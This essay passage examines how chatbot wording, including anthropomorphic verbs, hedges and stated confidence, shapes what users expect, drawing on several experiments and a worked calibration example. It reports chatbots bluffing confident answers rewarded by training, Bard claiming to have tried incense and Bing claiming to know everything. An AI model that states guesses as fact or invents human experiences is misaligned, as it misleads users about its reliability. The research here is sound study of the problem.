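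All of them also grouped words that may have opposite effects. A writer who says that a chatbot "knows" the closing time implies that the chatbot is right, while "thinks" leaves that open and may even suggest doubt. If "knows" raises people's expectations and "thinks" lowers them, the two effects could cancel out in a text that uses both.

A better experiment would describe one real chatbot in four versions of the same article:

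| | Implies that the answer is right | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Mental wording | "knows that the museum closes at six" | "thinks that the museum closes at six" |
| Plain wording | "correctly outputs that the museum closes at six" | "outputs that the museum closes at six" |

Comparing the two rows would isolate the effect of the mental words. Comparing "knows" with plain "outputs" would mix that effect with another, because only "knows" implies that the chatbot got the answer right.

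After reading, participants would say whether the chatbot knows various things, and estimate how many questions out of a hundred it would get right about famous painters, local voting rules and the art in village churches. The researchers would put the same questions to the chatbot and compare its scores with the estimates. A word that raises expectations isn't necessarily misleading, because it may correct the view of someone who had expected too little. Participants could also predict what else the chatbot can do, such as answer the same question in reverse. They could then use its answers to earn a small bonus, and decide each time whether to give up part of the bonus to check the answer.

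A fifth group would read that the chatbot had answered only 60 of 100 test questions correctly. If even that didn't lower people's estimates, finding no effect from the verbs would mean little.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose people's estimates typically vary by 20 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points. By the usual formula, each group needs about

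n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 3² ≈ 700

people, or 3,500 for all five groups.

It would still test only the effect of reading in one sitting. Most adults have been reading about "intelligent" machines that "learn" for years, so if these words influence people through repetition, they had already affected Hou's participants before the experiment, whichever version they read. A newspaper could test this by sending some subscribers one version of a weekly AI column and the rest another for six months, then asking them all how often they expect a chatbot to be right.

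## What a chatbot's own wording leads users to expect

Regular chatbot users read far more text written by chatbots than about them, and many of the sentences begin with "I". A tourist who asks about the Sistine Chapel may get "I know it can be crowded", "I think you'd love it", or three fluent paragraphs about the restoration with no "perhaps". If a friend wrote any of these, the wording would be a clue to what the friend knew.

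### Phrases that suggest a speaker

In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied 395 chatbot replies from 50 published sources, most of them from 2022 to 2024. In each case, someone had described the program as human-like or the exchange as harmful. At least two researchers marked every phrase in each reply that a reader might take as a sign of something human, and the team sorted the phrases into 19 types.

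Some types of chatbot wording, such as "I understand your interest" and "I will remember this conversation", suggest a speaker who knows, understands or remembers things. Microsoft's Bing Chat even wrote "I am Bing, and I know everything", and in another exchange it called itself "a leading expert in time and clocks".

Other types of wording suggest that the speaker has been somewhere or felt something. Google's Bard wrote, "once I started trying higher-quality incense, I realized how much better it is". A reader who believes this will think Bard has tried incense, though Bard probably learned to write such sentences from people's reviews. GPT-4's "Most I've seen", in the study of what blind people know about colour, was a milder example.

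Hedges such as "maybe" and "not quite sure" signal that an answer could be wrong, but they also suggest that the chatbot has examined its own knowledge and found its limits. DeVrio and colleagues point out that a hedge can therefore make users more careful while also making the chatbot seem more human. Denials can also make a chatbot seem more human. One chatbot wrote "I've never experienced loneliness as a human does", which leaves open the possibility that it experiences loneliness in some other way.

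The researchers used a loose standard for marking phrases and didn't test any readers, so the taxonomy lists phrases that might make a chatbot seem human. It doesn't show how much any of them changes what people think, and a phrase that makes a chatbot seem more human doesn't necessarily make it seem better informed.

### More human-like, but no more competent

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues at Google, which makes chatbots, tested that last point with 3,500 people in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025). In the first of two studies, 1,100 people in ten countries spent about four minutes chatting with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday matters such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated the chatbot as human-like, 90% as intelligent and 75% as conscious.

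The last figure is surprising because most people in the American surveys thought it very unlikely that ChatGPT has any experiences. But when participants described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, they mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot grasped their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than one in 200 brought up consciousness. The researchers suspect that a survey question about consciousness can prompt people to agree to something they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

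The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries. Each person got one of four versions of the chatbot. The least human-like version had a robot emoji, replied quickly in a neutral tone and kept to the facts. The most human-like had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, varied its reply speed, used slang and emojis, showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. People rated this version 0.386 points more human-like on a five-point scale, but not detectably more intelligent, competent or conscious.

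This fits the finding by Kadambi and colleagues that warmth and competence affect people's impressions in different ways, but there are two reasons for caution. If nine people in ten already consider a chatbot intelligent, its rating can't rise much further. And a chat about favourite dishes includes little that a chatbot could get right or wrong, so participants had few chances to judge what it knew. The researchers had also instructed every version not to claim human characteristics, so the experiment didn't test the effect of sentences like Bard's on incense.

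Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust by having participants decide how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with a real payoff. Participants entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions, and Bayes factors of 12 to 35 favoured no difference between any two versions. A design that made people generally more trusting should have raised these amounts, although entrusting points in a game isn't the same as believing an answer. Participants did write more messages to the most human-like version, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

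The results varied by country. The most human-like version seemed more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but the effect wasn't significant in Egypt, India or Japan. Brazilians given a human-like design wrote more, reported more trust and were more inclined to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend. Japanese participants who got the human-like look and style without the added warmth reported less trust and were less inclined to use the chatbot again. These differences may be real, but each rests on about 100 people per version, and the researchers call the analysis by country exploratory. That analysis involves 108 comparisons (three versions against the plainest one, on six outcomes, in six countries), and about five of those would look significant by chance even if design had no effect.

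Chatbots that give financial advice are a harder test because their users can lose money. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, gave 1,256 people a simulated adviser that had a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or "bot#156", and wrote in a friendly or machine-like style. The friendly style raised ratings of how human the adviser seemed by 0.29 points out of 7, and the photograph raised them by 0.20. The name made no difference, and no combination changed how much people trusted the adviser.

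In the same experiment, people who *found* the adviser more human-like did trust it more, whichever version they had seen. The correlation was 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust. Reani and colleagues think that seeming human produces the trust. But people who already trust an adviser may come to see it as more human-like, or some people may just give high ratings to everything. Researchers using only a survey would have found the correlations and might have concluded that the adviser's design caused the trust.

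Warmth may still do harm that overall trust doesn't capture. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people looked up information with either a warm or a neutral chatbot and could check its answers elsewhere. When the answers were wrong, they agreed with the warm chatbot more often. Warmth may sway a user who has no idea when a chapel closes, for example, while a user who is sure it closes at six will say so to either chatbot.

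### From one ability to another

Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan find that people generalise about language models in the same way they generalise about other people. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, which describes their work, gives the example of someone who is always correcting other people's grammar. His friends will assume that he also writes good sentences without having seen any, and they are probably right. Such an assumption is riskier with a system that can define a rhyme scheme and then fail to rhyme.

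If people generalise so freely, showing them more of what an assistant can do should make it seem cleverer. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* with 270 American Reddit users. Each saw a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant only summarised the post for some users, while for others it also tagged the topics and checked the facts. Half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

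Giving the assistant three functions instead of one raised ratings of its versatility by 0.40 on a standardised scale. Ratings of its intelligence rose by only 0.13, an increase that was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The explanation had no effect on perceived intelligence (−0.02), though a quarter of the people who were shown it said afterwards that they hadn't seen one. Neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably affected whether people thought the assistant able, honest or well-meaning.

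A longer list of features doesn't seem to make people think that an assistant knows more. But all three functions in Mao and colleagues' study dealt with one short post, and participants never saw the assistant succeed or fail at anything difficult. The study therefore didn't test the much bolder inference that worries people most, which a user makes when they watch a chatbot translate an Italian menu perfectly and then ask it about heart medication.

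### Ten answers about churches

Users may learn more from how sure each answer sounds than from a chatbot's manner. Researchers use two measures of how well anyone's confidence matches the facts, and a small invented example shows why they need both.

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions about churches in Rome. The network assigns each answer a probability that the user doesn't see. It assigns 80% to five answers, four of which are right, and 40% to the other five, two of which are right. All ten answers sound equally confident, and the user gives each one a 90% chance of being right.

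The first measure is calibration error. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |confidence − share right|

The network's error is 0, because 80% of the answers in the first group and 40% in the second are right. The user has only one group, with a confidence of 0.9 and six right answers out of ten, so the user's error is 0.3.

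A warier user might put 60% on every answer. Her error is also 0, but she can't tell which four answers are wrong. The second measure, discrimination, captures this. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one got the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Here there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The network gave the right answer higher confidence in 12, lower in 2 and equal in 10, so it scores (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Both users score 0.5, the same as chance.

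| | Confidence in the first five answers (four right) | Confidence in the last five (two right) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.71 |
| Trusting user | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Wary user | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trusting user, with hedges | 80% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.71 |

In the last row, the chatbot writes "I'm fairly sure" before the first five answers and "I'm not sure" before the others, and the trusting user adjusts. The facts and the network are unchanged. The user now does almost as well as the network because the wording passes on information the network already had.

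### What people think the model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both gaps with real answers. They define what a model "knows" as the probability it gives to its answer, a much weaker standard than most philosophers set for knowledge. Each of their 301 participants read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

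| Model | Discrimination by the model's own probabilities | Discrimination by people reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The people's calibration error was also much larger than the models', mostly because they overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of that. The researchers picked questions from across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% right, and anyone used to asking a chatbot easier questions would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions can't explain the gaps in the table, since the people and the models were judging the same answers.

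In a second experiment, the researchers varied the confidence and length of the explanations, which began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. A third version had no explanation, only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. People trusted answers with long explanations most and those with none least. But the longer explanations didn't help them pick out the right answers, as they scored 0.54 on discrimination with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

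People responded sensibly to the statements of confidence and believed an answer less when it began "I am not sure", but in this experiment the phrase was unrelated to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's own probability. In that subset, both gaps were clearly narrower than with the models' usual explanations, although people still tended to be less well calibrated than the models.

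This was a simulation, and nobody in the study used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. Someone who did might learn to read the phrases better over time, or stop noticing them. The matched wording also didn't help people answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no other source to check. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

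All three models are old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. In a 2025 statement from UC Irvine, Mark Steyvers described the problem as "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know". This disconnect would remain even if models became much more accurate, as long as their wrong answers sounded exactly like their right ones.

### Does "I'm not sure, but" help?

Small differences in phrasing can change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on trivia answers 4% of the time when the answers began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The rate for the neutral "I would answer it's" was 68%, the same as for "I'm fairly sure it's". People apparently treat an answer without any sign of doubt as a fairly confident one.

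Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied hedges in a more realistic setting in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time, and all of them could look things up elsewhere. In one group, half of the engine's answers began with something like "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

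People who saw the first-person hedges had less confidence in the engine, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. They apparently did better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. That isn't enough to show that the two kinds of hedge differ, but there is a plausible reason why they might. "It's not clear" can mean that nobody in medicine knows the answer yet, which would make searching pointless, while "I'm not sure" suggests that someone else may know.

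The rise in accuracy is surprising because Kim and colleagues attached the hedges to answers at random, so they gave no information about which answers were right. Random hedges can help when a system is wrong half the time and users can check its answers, because many of those answers need checking. If the system were right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers, and might persuade some of them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

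Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted this design in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. Their 192 participants answered similar medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was again wrong on half of them. This time the signs of doubt came from the model. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth group saw no scores.

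People who saw low-probability words marked in red as a warning agreed with the model more than people who saw no scores. Perhaps a few marked words made the unmarked ones look reliable. The highlighting was also an imperfect measure of doubt about the facts, because a model can give a word a low probability simply when there are several good ways to phrase the sentence. The other two displays made people less sure of their own answers without making them agree with the model more. Scores for each step also led people to do less checking of their own. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy, but each group had only about 48 people, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

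The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why "I'm not sure, but" helped and coloured words did not. *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026) still describes it as unclear how different styles of confidence indicator affect people's perceptions of chatbots.

Kim and colleagues mention an experiment that compared "thinks" with "knows", which the experiments on articles about AI never did. A system called ShapeBot explained its recommendations with either "ShapeBot thinks" or "ShapeBot knows", or in the first person. Both the verb and the use of "I" affected how much people relied on the system. A verb may matter more when someone is deciding whether to accept an answer than when they are reading a magazine article about technology.

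### Why training can reward a confident guess

A chatbot may not say "I'm not sure" even when its probabilities would justify it, and one likely reason is how developers score answers during training. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Students learn to guess for the same reason when multiple-choice tests don't penalize mistakes.

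A penalty changes this. If each wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, answering improves the expected score only when the answer is more likely right than wrong, and a three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%.

People who compare two answers during post-training can reward bluffing, much as a scoring formula can. If a rater has to choose between "I don't know who painted the altarpiece" and a paragraph that credits it to a plausible pupil of Perugino, and can't easily check, the paragraph looks more helpful. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that this is why chatbots "speak as if they know". His example is a model that gave the time in Tokyo to the minute and, when challenged, replied that it had no access to a clock. He doesn't test the argument with an experiment,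 and he overstates it when he writes that the preferences used in training don't encode truth at all. Raters do mark down errors they recognise, so the incentive to bluff is strongest where they can't recognise them.

His argument is stronger when he separates calibration from honest wording. A model may assign a 60% probability to the claim that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712, yet state it as fact. If 60% of the claims it assigns that probability are true, the probability is perfectly calibrated, but the reader never sees it.

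Steyvers and colleagues suggest two further causes, neither of which they tested. First, raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may make explanations more convincing than they should be. Second, the model may write its answer before its explanation. Once the text contains "The answer is velocity", the most likely continuation is an argument for velocity, because people who write such a sentence seldom go on to argue for something else. The explanation would then sound confident even if the network had been close to choosing another answer.

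### What developers ask of their models

Developers have tried to counter this with written rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reproduces an early version's list of default behaviours, which included "Express uncertainty". The default style in a later version was "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. If people accept more wrong answers from a warm chatbot, a friendly tone may undo some of the benefit of expressing uncertainty.

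Microsoft's guidance for designers gives "I'm not sure, but it seems" as an example of how to set users' expectations and cites the experiment by Kim and colleagues. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, as the red highlighting shows, and advises designers to test them on their own users.

DeVrio and colleagues cite four rules about human experience that Amelia Glaese and colleagues wrote for a DeepMind chatbot. The chatbot should not claim to have a body, to have relationships, to have opinions or emotions, or to be human. Bard's remark about incense would break the first rule, and a developer could catch many such sentences by searching for phrases like "when I tried". Applied strictly, the rules might also block useful replies, such as telling a user which of two translations reads better, because that looks very much like an opinion.

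A rule about uncertainty is harder to enforce, because nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether it is too confident. "The chapel closes at six" needs a hedge if the model is relying on a page from three years ago, but not if it has just read the museum's notice. The developer has to compare the wording of many answers with how often they are right, separately for different subjects. Even then, a model that gives a high probability to the wrong closing time can write "I'm sure" without breaking the rule.
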